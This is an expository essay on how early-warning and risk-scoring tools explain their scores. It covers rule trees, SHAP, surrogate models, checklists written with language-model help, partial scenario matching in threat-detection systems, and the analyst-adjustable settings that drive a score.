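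*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes the same gap, which Clancey found when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Under one rule, doctors should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule base does not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Asking physicians did not always help, since they often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. Clancey also separated rules that rest on a definition or a well-understood cause from those that rest on a correlation nobody can explain. This distinction would help a conflict analyst puzzled by the Early Warning Project's indicator about the unaccepted UN protocol, which could carry the note "more common before past mass killings; not known to cause them".

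Each indicator in a rule tree should therefore have a short note explaining why it counts, what evidence supports it, and when it misleads. Swartout warned that programmers can change stored text and code independently, so that the two no longer match. If someone extends the recruitment window from 60 to 90 days, the note may still describe a 60-day window. His solution was a system that wrote the program from stated medical facts and principles and recorded how it derived each step. A warning desk can get some of the same protection by storing the note and the rule in one record and requiring an expert to approve both after any change. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) came to regard such notes as design rationales, which help later readers understand why someone wrote a rule and improve it. They do not prove that the rule is right.

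Professionals seem to find justifications more convincing than traces. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practising auditors judge the output of a simulated auditing system. They compared a trace of the reasoning steps, a justification of those steps, and an account of the system's overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification changed the auditors' attitudes most. However, the experiment measured acceptance, which can also rise when the advice is wrong. Ye and Johnson expected the result to carry over to other fields where decisions are weighty and hard to verify. Conflict warning is such a field, but because its scores are hard to verify, a bad score with a persuasive justification could go unnoticed for a long time.

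### Three ways to explain a learned model

A learned model has no expert-written tree to display. Its designers can replace it with a model simple enough to read, fit a tree that imitates it, or calculate how much each input contributed to a particular score.

The case for a readable model depends on how much accuracy is lost by using one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that the loss is often negligible when the data are tables of meaningful variables. When she and her colleagues predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1 percent in performance. They gained far more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. In criminal justice, she reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial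 tool that takes more than 130 inputs. Long input forms are also more likely to contain errors. If each entry independently has a 1 percent chance of being mistyped, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Language models can now help write such short models. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AgentScore, which produces checklists in which each line is worth one point. A language model proposes rules within a fixed grammar, such as a threshold on a measurement or a change over time. It receives summary statistics but no patient records. Ordinary code then tests each rule on patient data and discards rules that predict poorly or flag largely the same patients as a rule already kept. A second language-model agent can reject rules that make no clinical sense, and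 a third assembles the checklist, with code again measuring the result.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tried this on eight hospital prediction tasks. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random patient who had the outcome scores higher than one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. AgentScore averaged 0.71, logistic regression 0.72 and a decision tree 0.73. When a language model wrote the checklist without the testing loop, the average fell to 0.59, so much of AgentScore's performance came from the data checks. Eighteen clinicians also compared four of the checklists with scores from a rival method that uses unequal weights. They were told to assume equal accuracy, and in 71 percent of judgements they preferred AgentScore's checklist for ease of use at the bedside. This is evidence of what clinicians like to use, but a warning desk would still have to measure precision at its own base rate.

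Even a four-line checklist can count one measurement twice. AgentScore produced one for cystic fibrosis in which two points mean a high risk of death. One line gives a point for lung function at or below 50 percent of the predicted value, and another gives a point for 30 percent or below. A patient at 28 percent therefore reaches the high-risk threshold on lung function alone. An expert can see this in seconds and decide whether it is sensible, which is a good argument for short models.

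If the owners want to keep a complex model, they can fit a surrogate tree. They run the model on many past cases, then train a small tree to reproduce the model's scores instead of the real outcomes. The analyst sees the tree, while the complex model still makes the predictions. The tree is a useful explanation only if it agrees closely with the model, and the overall agreement rate is misleading when events are rare. The conflict desk's tool flags 115 of 2,000 districts, so a tree that never raised an alert would agree with it on 94 percent of districts and explain none of the alerts. Designers should measure agreement among the alerts and close to the threshold, using cases they did not use to fit the tree. If the tree and the model disagree about the district an analyst is viewing, the tool should withhold the tree's explanation.

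The remaining option, feature contributions, divides up one score among its inputs. The best-known version is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the inputs one at a time, noting how far each moves the prediction. Since the order matters, it averages over all possible orders. For input *i* among *n* inputs:

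*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* runs over every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known.

The district's tension branch illustrates the averaging. The simplest starting point has neither protests nor arrests. Revealing the protests first adds nothing, because the AND node also requires arrests, and revealing the arrests then adds 40 points. In the reverse order, the protests get the 40 points. Averaging the two orders gives each finding 20 points, so their contributions now add up to the branch's 40. These averages don't show that neither finding would have counted without the other, but the tree does.

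For a weighted sum, the formula reduces to the weight times the difference between this case's value and the average, if the calculation treats the inputs as independent. Suppose the branches average 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 across all 2,000 districts, for an average score of 18.

| Branch | Points in the tree | SHAP contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | 40 | 40 × (1 − 0.2) = +32 |
| Preparation | 20 | 40 × (0.5 − 0.1) = +16 |
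| Weakened restraints | 0 | 20 × (0 − 0.3) = −6 |
| Total | 60 | +42, on top of the average of 18 |

Both columns are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. The −6 means that the district has fewer recorded signs of weakened restraints than the average district. An analyst will probably read it as evidence of safety, although part of it comes from a peace committee that nobody has heard from. *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) describes the same problem in child welfare. Three past reports of abuse can lower a child's score if the average child in the database has more, and a screener who sees this may stop trusting a model that is working correctly. A heading such as "compared with the average district" would reduce the confusion.

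To calculate *v*(*S*) for a more complex model, the software has to fill in the inputs it is treating as unknown, often with values from other cases. It may then run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a landlocked district under naval blockade.

### The dispute over post-hoc explanation

Surrogate trees and feature contributions for a complex model are post-hoc explanations, in which a second method explains a score after the model has produced it. Rudin argues that nobody should rely on such explanations for high-stakes decisions. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model completely would make the original model unnecessary. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the user cannot tell which explanations are wrong.

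Rudin does not consider agreement between the two outputs enough either, because an explanation can reach the same predictions from different inputs. She gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Since race correlates with both, a model can imitate COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS does not. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. She also points out that COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. A list of the inputs that raised a score would not show them this omission.

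Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but defend them. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and others still rely on them. Scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. They argue that a doctor who can do this is better able to decide how much weight to give the output. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise favours refining the methods and validating them systematically over abandoning them.

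The reply shows that an unfaithful explanation can be useful, but each tool needs its own evidence of this. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite findings that some methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models, and that explanations with no content produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. Rudin's argument is strongest against surrogates and weaker against contributions for a weighted sum, where the arithmetic is exact and the main danger is misreading the comparison.

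Most early-warning tools use tables of named indicators, and Rudin finds that simple models perform nearly as well as complex ones on this kind of data. The tools' owners should build the best readable model they can and compare it with the complex one on the same past cases, limiting both to the number of alerts their analysts can handle. If the complex model finds clearly more of the events, each input's contribution to the score can help an analyst decide which inputs to check, but her assessment should still cite the underlying reports.

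### Rationales written by language models

A language model can turn any score into a fluent paragraph, but how far to trust the paragraph depends on the model's input. If the input is the stored values of a rule tree, the paragraph paraphrases a known computation, and software can check that each number matches and that each sentence links to a leaf. A language model given only the district's data and a score from some other model has no information about how that score was computed, so it can only produce a plausible explanation. This post-hoc explanation is even less connected to the computation than a surrogate tree, whose agreement with the scoring model has at least been measured.

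The hardest case is a language model that sets the score and then explains it. The explanation is also generated text, and it may leave out what moved the score. Designers can test this by deleting the arrests that the rationale calls decisive and running the case again. If the score stays at 60, the rationale was wrong about what mattered, unless another finding kept the score up, as can happen at an OR node. They can also add an irrelevant detail, such as a note that a senior official is worried about the district. If the score rises and the note is missing from the rationale, the rationale is unfaithful. Repeating both tests over a few hundred stored cases gives a failure rate that the owners can publish with the tool.

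AgentScore avoids the problem by using language models only to build the checklist. Once the checklist is finished, anyone can compute the score by hand, and the ticked lines are the complete explanation.

### What to put on the screen

In two studies, researchers asked professionals what they wanted to see beside a risk score. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child-welfare screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that a child would be removed from home within two years. In a practice session where teams saw only the score, they tended to disregard it when it contradicted their intuition. The researchers then built a display, Sibyl, with several screens. One listed the factors in the case with a bar for each SHAP contribution, red for higher risk and blue for lower. Thirteen screeners used Sibyl on real case descriptions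 paired with synthetic data. They called the factor list helpful in 91.8 percent of case analyses, compared with 20.5 percent for a screen showing how factors were distributed among past cases with the same score and 16.4 percent for one that let them try different values. Nobody chose the ranking of factors by their general importance to the model.

The hospital study was more exploratory. Researchers showed prototype displays of a score for patient deterioration to 15 physicians and nurses with critical-care experience, and revised the designs after seven interviews. The clinicians thought the score was most useful for deciding which patient to see first. Some wanted to know what had driven it, while others were not very interested in how it was composed unless that helped them care for the patient. Both studies recorded preferences and opinions, but neither measured whether such displays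 improve decisions.

A sensible default is to open the branches of the rule tree that contributed to the score and fold each of the others into one line. Sibyl's first version listed more than 400 factors, many with a weight at or near zero, and a screener complained of seeing too many. The revised version showed ten, with a button for the rest. Screeners spent five to ten minutes on a case, so they could not have used a full tree, however faithful it was. But hiding everything behind a click may keep analysts from looking at it. The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* found signs that even a single keystroke can affect whether a user looks at an explanation. The folded lines must stay visible, because an analyst who sees only the positive findings gets a one-sided case for the alarm.

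**How to show contributions.** Bars let readers find the main drivers quickly. Zytek and colleagues labelled them "risk factors" and "protective factors" because the screeners already thought in those terms. Some hospital clinicians were content with "moderate" and "high" instead of exact figures. Such labels are enough for a quick triage list, but an analyst who has to explain why a district only just reached the threshold needs the figures. The order of the bars may also matter, because people give more weight to what they have seen recently or remember easily. Zytek and colleagues suspected that listing protective factors first could lead to different decisions than listing risk factors first, but they did not test this.

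The bars sometimes increased trust for a poor reason. When screeners explained why they had trusted a score, they most often said that it matched their own intuition. A designer who measured only trust would be tempted to show the factors that experts already agree with.

**What to call the indicators.** The Colorado model was a weighted sum, one of the simplest kinds of learned model, but its inputs still confused people. It held a child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no age bands, so one version of age could have a large bar and another none. Zytek and colleagues merged the versions and added up their contributions. Screeners also found it hard to interpret "true" and "false" beside a description, so "child has siblings: false" became "child does not have siblings". In the hospital study, clinicians had trouble with odds ratios and percentiles because the comparison group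 was unclear. They also disliked "comet" graphs, whose tails showed the spread and age of readings. Familiar names are safer if they are accurate. If the software counts news articles about protests, the label "protests" will mislead an analyst in any week when one march gets heavy coverage.

**Links to source reports.** Links let the analyst check a finding and cite it. On the conflict desk's screen, the line about arrests should open both reports and show when the event happened and when each report was published. Links mislead when they make one source look like several. If both reports copy the same news agency, the arrests have a single source, and the whole alert depends on it. The display should therefore group copies and count independent sources. The age of the information also matters. Hospital clinicians suggested greying out laboratory results more than 24 hours old, and one asked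 whether the score used only the last recorded observation of a patient's alertness.

Clinicians wanted to see whether a score was rising or falling, and one clinician would pay less attention to a high score if it was falling than if it was rising. For the district, the display might read "40 last week, 60 now: arms delivery reported on 10 April". A change can mislead if the reason isn't shown. If there are 14 protests again next month, the number will no longer have doubled within a month, so the tension branch will return 0 and the score will drop by 40 points, even though there is as much unrest as before. The display needs to show whether a change came from new events, old events leaving a time window, corrected data, or the owners' changes to the model or its parameters.

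**Missing data.** The district's restraints branch scores 0 for two reasons. Observers have confirmed that the peacekeepers are still there, but nobody knows whether the peace committee is meeting. If both appear as "no", the analyst will assume that the committee is meeting. In Sibyl, a screener noticed that two parents' missing dates of birth appeared as a large blue bar, as though not knowing them protected the child. The model had presumably picked up a pattern in how staff fill in records, but the display presented it as a fact about the family.

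The remedy is to show three states (present, absent and unknown) and to give the score as a range when something is unknown. If the committee has collapsed, the restraints branch returns 1 and the score is 80, so this district's score should be shown as 60 to 80. Ranges become useless if half the indicators are unknown, because nearly every district could then be anywhere on the scale. It then helps more to list the two or three unknowns that would change the score most, so that someone can investigate them. Silence can also be evidence. A committee that has reported every fortnight for years and then sends nothing for seven weeks may well have stopped meeting. A telephone call to its chair would settle whether it has, which makes a difference of 20 points to the score.

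## Showing scenarios that are only partly matched

The district's rule tree gives points for a recruitment drive followed by an arms delivery, regardless of who recruited and who received the arms. A scenario is a written pattern of events and relations that experts expect before the harmful event. It can require that the same armed group both recruited and received the arms. Most of the cases a tool finds will match only part of a scenario. For these, the analyst needs to see which elements are present, how they connect and what is missing.

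### Why a tool cannot wait for the full pattern

The last element of a scenario often appears just before the event, when little time remains to prevent it, and it may never reach the data. *A Graph-Based, Systems Approach for Detecting Violent Extremist Radicalization Trajectories* (Hung, 2017) compared the recorded behaviour of 135 known violent extremists in the United States with a pattern of 23 signs of radicalisation. Each person matched between 3 and 16 signs, so a tool that required all 23 would have flagged none of them.

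In *XLab* (2018), Simek, Davis and colleagues describe a warning system built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They explain that evidence may only partly match a scenario because analysts can observe only part of a threatening activity, and the experts who write the scenario may know only part of how the activity works. Looser matching can also find variants that nobody had thought of.

But looser matching also brings in more harmless cases. Suppose a scenario has eight elements. When the event really is coming, the tool records each element with a probability of 80 percent. In ordinary cases each element turns up by coincidence with a probability of 20 percent. If the elements are independent, the results are:

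| Elements required | Real cases matched | Ordinary cases matched, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 17% | 0.03 |
| At least 7 | 50% | 0.8 |
| At least 6 | 80% | 12 |
| At least 5 | 94% | 104 |
| At least 4 | 99% | 563 |

Accepting six of the eight elements looks like a good trade-off here. Lowering the threshold to four finds few additional real cases, and they are hard to pick out among hundreds of false ones. In practice, false matches usually become a problem sooner, because innocent elements tend to occur together. Someone who hires a marquee for any reason will probably hire chairs too.

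### Event trees and event streams

In an invented example, a town council wants early notice of street parties so that it can divert buses. Its staff expect a residents' association to poll its members on a date, then hire a marquee, apply for a drinks licence and find a band. If staff join these four events with AND and sequence nodes, the tree, evaluated strictly, returns 0 until the last event arrives. A more useful display highlights each leaf when its event arrives, so that staff can see how much of the scenario has been matched so far.

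Flammini, Gaglione and Pragliola developed a framework of this kind, called DETECT (Decision Triggering Event Composer and Tracker), to protect infrastructure such as railways. Experts write each threat scenario in a formal event language and store it in a repository. The software builds detection models from the stored scenarios and feeds them events from cameras, motion detectors and other sensors. When it recognises a combination of events, it reports the detected or suspected scenario, an alarm level that tracks the scenario's progress, and a probability of attack. According to *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Multi-sensor Situation Recognition in Transit Surveillance Scenarios*, one aim was to spare operators the false alarms that occur when each sensor raises alarms separately.

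The screen should show a scenario's progress and its probability separately. Suppose 40 associations a year poll their members, hire a marquee and apply for a licence, but only 10 go on to hold a street party, while the others run plant sales and summer fairs. Once an association has taken these three steps, the tree is three-quarters full, but the probability of a party is 25 percent. An analyst who sees only a bar filled to 75 percent could easily mistake that for the probability.

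*A robust approach for on-line and off-line threat detection* (Flammini, Pragliola and colleagues, 2011) extends DETECT to measure how similar the tree of observed events is to each stored tree. A scenario can then still match when a sensor has missed an event or an expert has described one wrongly. For example, if another department mislays the licence application, the council's tree of observed events is still similar to the stored tree for a street party. The developers also compared stored scenarios with each other to find redundant ones, which could otherwise raise two alerts about one case. After an incident, investigators can search old records for suspicious behaviour that no stored scenario describes.

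Flammini and colleagues were trying the method in railway protection at the time. Accepting incomplete matches almost automatically gives earlier warning. It is harder to establish how many extra false alarms operators receive, and that number depends on how much similarity the tool requires.

Complex event processing applies the same idea to a continuous stream of data, checking each event against stored patterns as it arrives, often within a time window. The EU project RED-Alert, which began in 2017, used this technique to look for terrorist content on social media. Other modules first analysed text, images, sound and the links between accounts, and the event processor looked for patterns in their results.

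Naqvi, Williams and colleagues report in *Towards Fully Integrated Real-time Detection Framework for Online Contents Analysis* that RED-Alert's alerts at first depended on exact matches. Its developers intended to move to probabilistic patterns because the inputs are uncertain. For example, software may misidentify a flag in a video. If a pattern needs three such findings and each is 80 percent certain, all three are correct only about half the time, assuming independent errors. Even an apparently complete match may therefore include a wrong finding, so the display should show how certain each element is.

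*Complex Project to Develop Real Tools for Identifying and Countering Terrorism* (Florea, Potlog and colleagues) describes a staged approach in which one event processor passes partial results to another. For the council, one stage might recognise "association preparing an outdoor event" and the next might wait for a band. Staff can understand that intermediate result and can see it on screen weeks before the pattern is complete. However, an error in an early stage carries over into later ones, so each stage should link back to the events behind it.

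Florea and colleagues call their event processor "probably a bit simplistic". They had to keep it generic and build it without real intelligence data, which police forces guard closely. CORDIS's *Real-time Early Detection and Alert System for Online Terrorist Content* is the project's report to the EU for the period to September 2020. It lists completed core modules, a first integrated release and plans to validate the system with five law-enforcement agencies, but gives no figures on detection or on what officers did with the alerts.

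### Matching networks of people and events

Graph matching suits scenarios that depend on relations. It represents both the scenario and the data as networks, in which nodes are people, organisations, places or events and links are the relations between them. XLab's network held about 40 million nodes and 140 million links, drawn from open sources. An exact search returns only the parts of the data network that contain every node and link in the scenario.

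For an inexact search, XLab picks a well-connected node that fits one element of the scenario. It looks nearby for nodes that fit the other elements, then finds paths that connect them, passing through extra nodes where no direct link exists. The analyst chooses how many results to see. Simek and colleagues score each result with this formula:

*G* = (−2*u* − *e* + 3*c* + *m*) / (3*t* + *q*)

The scenario has *q* nodes and *t* links. In the result, *m* nodes match scenario nodes, and *c* links directly join two matching nodes. The formula subtracts one point for each of the *e* nodes that are not in the scenario, and two points for each of the *u* nodes that have no connection to the others. A perfect match scores 1.

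Suppose the council rewrites its scenario as a chain of four nodes and three links: a resident chairs an association, the association has hired a marquee, and a band will play in the marquee. Then *q* is 4, *t* is 3 and the denominator is 13.

| Result | *u* | *e* | *c* | *m* | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four nodes, directly linked | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 13/13 = 1 |
| No band | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9/13 = 0.69 |
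| All four nodes, but a caterer stands between the association and the marquee | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9/13 = 0.69 |
| No marquee, and a band with no link to the association | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4/13 = 0.31 |

Two very different cases score 0.69. In the first, the band is missing. The association may still be looking for one, or its members may be planning a plant sale, and the council can ask the chair or wait. In the second, there is a caterer between the association and the hired marquee and band. The association may once have used this caterer, who has now hired both for somebody's wedding. Asking the hire firm for the delivery address would settle it. Nobody can distinguish these cases by the score alone, so the display has to draw the network, perhaps with solid lines for matched links, dashed outlines for missing nodes and a separate colour for extra ones.

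In the bottom row of the table, leaving the unconnected band out of the result would raise the score from 4/13 to 5/13, because a matching node adds one point but loses two if it is unconnected. Finding the band therefore moves the case down the list, even though an analyst would want to know about it. The formula also gives every matching node the same credit, although a band willing to play in a residential street is a far better clue than a chair, which every association has. Like the rule tree's points total, *G* is not a probability.

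Simek and colleagues tested one query about people's past employers and present location. The data contained no exact matches, but the inexact search found all nine equivalent ones, which had a slightly different form. They caution that recall "varies widely" with the size and structure of the scenario and the data. They also planted a scenario in the network and used exact matching to narrow tens of thousands of people down to three. The display grouped people by which criteria they met, so those who met every criterion formed their own cluster. Finding a planted pattern shows that the search works, but not how often real threats would resemble the pattern or how many harmless people would.

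Searches also need to be fast, because an analyst who has to wait minutes after each change will try few alternatives and will probably stop at the first pattern that looks convincing. An unoptimised exact search of the full network for a single link between a person and an organisation took about five minutes on an eight-core machine. For inexact searches that included an order in time, Simek and colleagues roughly halved the running time by checking dates during the search instead of adding comparison nodes beforehand. They also restricted some searches to the neighbourhood of nodes that could match.

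### Patterns built from known offenders

A search that accepts any partial match will return many people who have done one ordinary thing. Hung and Jayasumana (2016), in *Investigative Simulation*, reduced their number by sorting a scenario's elements into types. Some acts, such as opening a social media account or buying a firearm, count only in combination with more suspicious ones. Indicators are unusual enough to contribute on their own. Red flags, such as an expressed threat, justify a closer look by themselves. The software reports a person only if they match at least one indicator or red flag, and it lists people with red flags first, followed by those with the most matched elements. The display greys out unmatched elements.

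Hung and Jayasumana tested the method on a harmless question by searching a network of more than 470,000 nodes for bloggers who had written about older versions of Windows and then about Windows 7. The top 20 results agreed with an exhaustive search, so the software found what the query specified. They also reconstructed two terrorism cases from court records and other open sources. In one, the 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, the signs were spread across three people. A display organised by person could have shown three incomplete matches when the analyst needed to see one fuller match for the group. Such reconstructions are useful for finding flaws like this, but the researchers already knew whom to look at and what had happened.

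Hung's dissertation developed the approach into INSiGHT, which follows each match over time. *INSiGHT* (2018), a later journal article, presents it as a way to help police decide where to spend limited investigative effort. Each person has a curve that rises as new signs appear, and old signs can fade. The fading follows this formula:

weight = ½ [1 − tanh((*χ* − *β*) / *ξ*)]

Here *χ* is the time since the sign last occurred, *β* is the age at which it counts half, and *ξ* controls how gradually it fades. In a trial on invented data, Hung set *β* to 18 months and *ξ* to 9 months for radical posts. A post then keeps about 79 percent of its weight after a year and 2 percent after three years. This keeps a few angry posts from counting against someone permanently. But on the curve, a sign that has faded looks the same as one that never occurred, so the display should still list it with its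 date.

Hung acknowledges a more serious limitation in the study of the 135 offenders. He had no comparable data on people who showed some of the signs but never turned violent, so he could not say what score should raise an alert. The 23 signs include disillusionment, personal crisis, underemployment and dropping out of education. Even if most offenders had been through a personal crisis, that would help to pick them out only if it were less common among everyone else. Hung sensibly treated seven such signs as innocuous alone, but he had no data on ordinary people to base this on. His data came from Jytte Klausen, a politics professor at Brandeis University, and her team. It covered only those offenders, out of more than 300, about whom there was enough public information to code. Offenders with sparser records might match even fewer signs.

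To test INSiGHT on data where he knew the right answers, Hung simulated 1,000 customers of a home-improvement shop, some of whom were refitting a kitchen, tiling a room or insulating an attic. He matched their purchases against a list of materials and tools for each project. The AUROC was 0.94 to 0.96, where guessing gives 0.5. But catching every customer who was doing a project meant wrongly flagging 18 to 38 percent of the rest.

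About a quarter of these shoppers were doing each project. For attic insulation, the easiest project to detect, roughly two-thirds of the flagged customers would therefore actually be insulating their attics. At the conflict desk, where violence occurs in 1 percent of districts, the same error rate would mean that only about 5 percent of the flagged districts had violence. Hung warns that such rates could give police far too many false leads.

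A fitted model that gave some purchases more weight than others ranked the shoppers better than counting matched elements did. For the kitchen project, the model caught 86 percent of the right customers and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the rest, while the match score at its best caught 84 percent and wrongly flagged 15 percent. A tool could rank cases with a fitted model and show the matched pattern beside each one, as long as the screen makes clear that the two come from different calculations. Fitting such a model still requires data on ordinary people.

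*Investigative Pattern Detection Framework for Counterterrorism* (Muramudalige, Hung and colleagues, 2023) describes INSPECT, which combines this kind of matching with software that finds signs of radicalisation in documents. An investigator controls the search and can ask for exact or close matches. *Dynamic, Graph-Based Risk Assessments for the Detection of Violent Extremist Radicalization Trajectories* (Jayasumana and Klausen, 2021) reports that the project assembled detailed biographies of 299 American and British jihadists, and that coding one person's record took ten hours on average. The project included only people who had been convicted in court, had died committing a terrorist act, or had publicly declared themselves foreign fighters. The only comparison group was a small set of "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, and they cannot represent the general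 population.

Muramudalige, Hung and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Investigative Pattern Detection via Inexact Matching and Graph Databases*, added a scoring method for incomplete or inconsistent data. They evaluated it on synthetic radicalisation data, hospital intensive-care records and a crime dataset. This is evidence that the technique works on different kinds of records, but it does not solve the problem of the missing comparison group.

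Researchers can include a comparison group even in a small study. Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, trained a classifier on 839 quotations from 48 people. Besides terrorists and extremists, they included politicians as a substitute for the general population, and Islamic campaigners against violence so that the software would not learn to treat talk about Islam as a warning sign. Politicians are not typical of the public. The campaigners are the better comparison group because they resemble the target group in the respect most likely to mislead the software. A conflict desk could do the same by collecting data on districts where protests, arrests and recruitment all occurred but no violence followed.

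### Browsing partial matches

A list of partial matches sorted only by completeness can put an urgent case near the bottom. Hung found red flags among both low-scoring and high-scoring offenders, which supports listing red flags first. Analysts should also be able to sort by the newest element, since a half-complete match that gained two elements yesterday may matter more than a fuller one that has not changed for a year. The screen should also show the total, for example "showing 20 of 563". Otherwise, an analyst who sees only the top 20 may not realise that hundreds of other cases fit almost as well, which makes the pattern a poor guide.

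**Grouping near-duplicates.** One party can produce many matches. If three residents share the chair, the association has hired two marquees, and two bands will play in each, the software can fill the four-node chain in 12 ways. An analyst who asks for the ten best results might see the same party ten times. The display should collapse these matches into one case with a note such as "12 variants", and let her open it to see how the variants differ. Hung and Jayasumana chose a matching method that lets several acts fill the same element, so a person who posts 50 similar messages appears once.

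A failed search for one element of a scenario is evidence against that scenario. Analysts can overlook this because they may assume, sometimes correctly, that a missing element exists and nobody has seen it yet. Suppose the council considers a street party and a plant sale equally likely. By this date, 80 percent of street parties would have a band in the local listings, compared with 5 percent of plant sales. If staff check the listings and find no band, the probability of a party falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95), or 17 percent. If nobody has checked, it stays at 50 percent. Unless the display distinguishes these two cases, the missing band appears as the same grey node in both.

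| Why the band is missing | What the screen could show | Effect on the match |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | "Bands usually book in June; today is 10 May" | None yet |
| Nobody has looked | "Listings not checked" | None until someone checks |
| Staff looked and found nothing | "No band in listings up to 1 July" | Counts against a party |
| Other evidence contradicts it | "Newsletter announces a plant sale with no music" | Counts strongly against a party |

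To assign these labels, the tool must store when each element is due and which sources would reveal it. Experts can supply both when they write the scenario. If they cannot name any source that would reveal an element, it will stay grey in every case, and they should probably remove it from the pattern.

A list of missing elements can encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits what one already thinks. An analyst who believes in the scenario and has found three elements will look for the fourth, and if she searches long enough she will often find something that resembles it. Each missing element should therefore come with an observation that would count against the scenario. Next to "find out whether a band is coming", the council's screen might suggest "ask the hire firm whether the marquee is for a wedding". Refuting evidence should also stay visible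 after someone has found it, because *G* has no term for contradiction and a newsletter announcing a plant sale would leave the score at 0.69.

**Showing rival scenarios side by side.** In Hung's simulated shopping data, evidence for one scenario often matched another. Of the 1,750 purchases that matched the kitchen list, 64 percent came from kitchen projects, 23 percent from tiling and 13 percent from unrelated shopping. Tile grout was on both the kitchen and tiling lists, so buying it moved a customer closer to matching both, while a kitchen sink was only on the kitchen list. If the display shows the two lists side by side and highlights the items they do not share, the analyst can see which observation would distinguish them.

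One of the columns should hold an innocent explanation. A conflict analyst who sees armed men arriving and a rise in protests and arrests might compare "preparation for an attack" with "security operation before an election". If most of the evidence fits both, even a match that looks complete is only weak evidence of a coming attack. The tool's designers have to write the innocent scenarios as carefully as the threatening ones, or the comparison will be biased towards the threatening ones.

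Browsing also exposes many harmless people to scrutiny. Florea and colleagues replaced identities in RED-Alert with surrogate labels, which only the law-enforcement agencies could reverse. A display could likewise hide names while an analyst looks through weak matches and show them only after she records a reason to pursue a case. While the names are hidden, she may be unable to apply what she knows about a person, such as that he is a journalist who follows extremists for his work.

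### Effects on analysts' decisions

The developers of DETECT, RED-Alert, XLab, INSiGHT and INSPECT have described their methods and, in several cases, tested the matching. No study of these systems appears to have measured whether analysts make better decisions when they are shown partial matches. Simek and colleagues let the analyst or another expert judge whether an inexact match is of interest, but did not test how well people do this.

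The closest evidence comes from computer security. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes software that learns which background information analysts consult when they investigate an alert, then suggests what to look at. In a user study, a single round of suggestions raised participants' accuracy in classifying alerts by 21.1 percent and cut their time by 24 percent. The participants were not practicing security analysts, and the display did not show partly matched scenarios, but the result makes it plausible that advice on what to check next would help an analyst more than the match score does. Designers could test that advice separately before they work on drawing whole networks.

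## Letting analysts change weights, time windows and thresholds

The conflict desk's experts chose the settings behind the district's score of 60. They gave the three branches weights of 40, 40 and 20, compared protests month by month, and set the alert threshold at 60. Each of these settings is a parameter, and a well-informed analyst could defend different ones. If the tool lets her change them, she can see how far the warning depends on choices she disputes, but she can also keep adjusting them until the score matches what she already believed.

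### Trying, overruling and changing the model

In a private what-if analysis, the analyst tries other settings on her own screen without changing the official score. Every user should be able to do this, because poorly chosen settings do no harm unless the resulting score gets into a report. Someone could paste a screenshot of it into one, so the display should print "what-if, not the official score" across any altered figure.

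An override lets an analyst decide a single case differently from what the score indicates. She might close the district's alert despite its score of 60, or escalate another district that scored 40. The person responsible for the case should be able to do this, since she may have information that the tool lacks. The software should store her decision beside the computed score without changing the score. If she could replace the 60 with a 40, nobody could later work out whether the tool or the analyst had been wrong. Where a bad override could do serious harm, overrides can require a supervisor's approval, as they do in some child-welfare cases in Allegheny County.

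A change to the model alters the scores of all 2,000 districts, including those nobody is looking at. Such changes should be made by a small group that includes experts who can justify a weight or a time window, someone who can test it on past cases, and the manager who answers for missed events. The threshold should be mainly the manager's decision, because it sets how many false alarms the desk will accept to catch one more event, and analysts can't determine that from regional knowledge. If each analyst set her own threshold, the same district could raise an alert on one screen and not on the next, and the desk could no longer state its precision or recall.

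The same slider could serve any of these purposes, so the screen has to show which one it serves before the analyst moves it.

### What the changes do to the district

Suppose an analyst thinks that arms deliveries are better evidence than protests. She changes the weights from 40, 40 and 20 to 30, 50 and 20. The tension branch still returns 1, preparation 0.5 and weakened restraints 0:

score = 30 × 1 + 50 × 0.5 + 20 × 0 = 55

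The alert disappears even though she moved weight to a branch where the district shows warning signs. That branch is only half satisfied, so each point of weight she moves there from tension adds half as much to the score as it did before.

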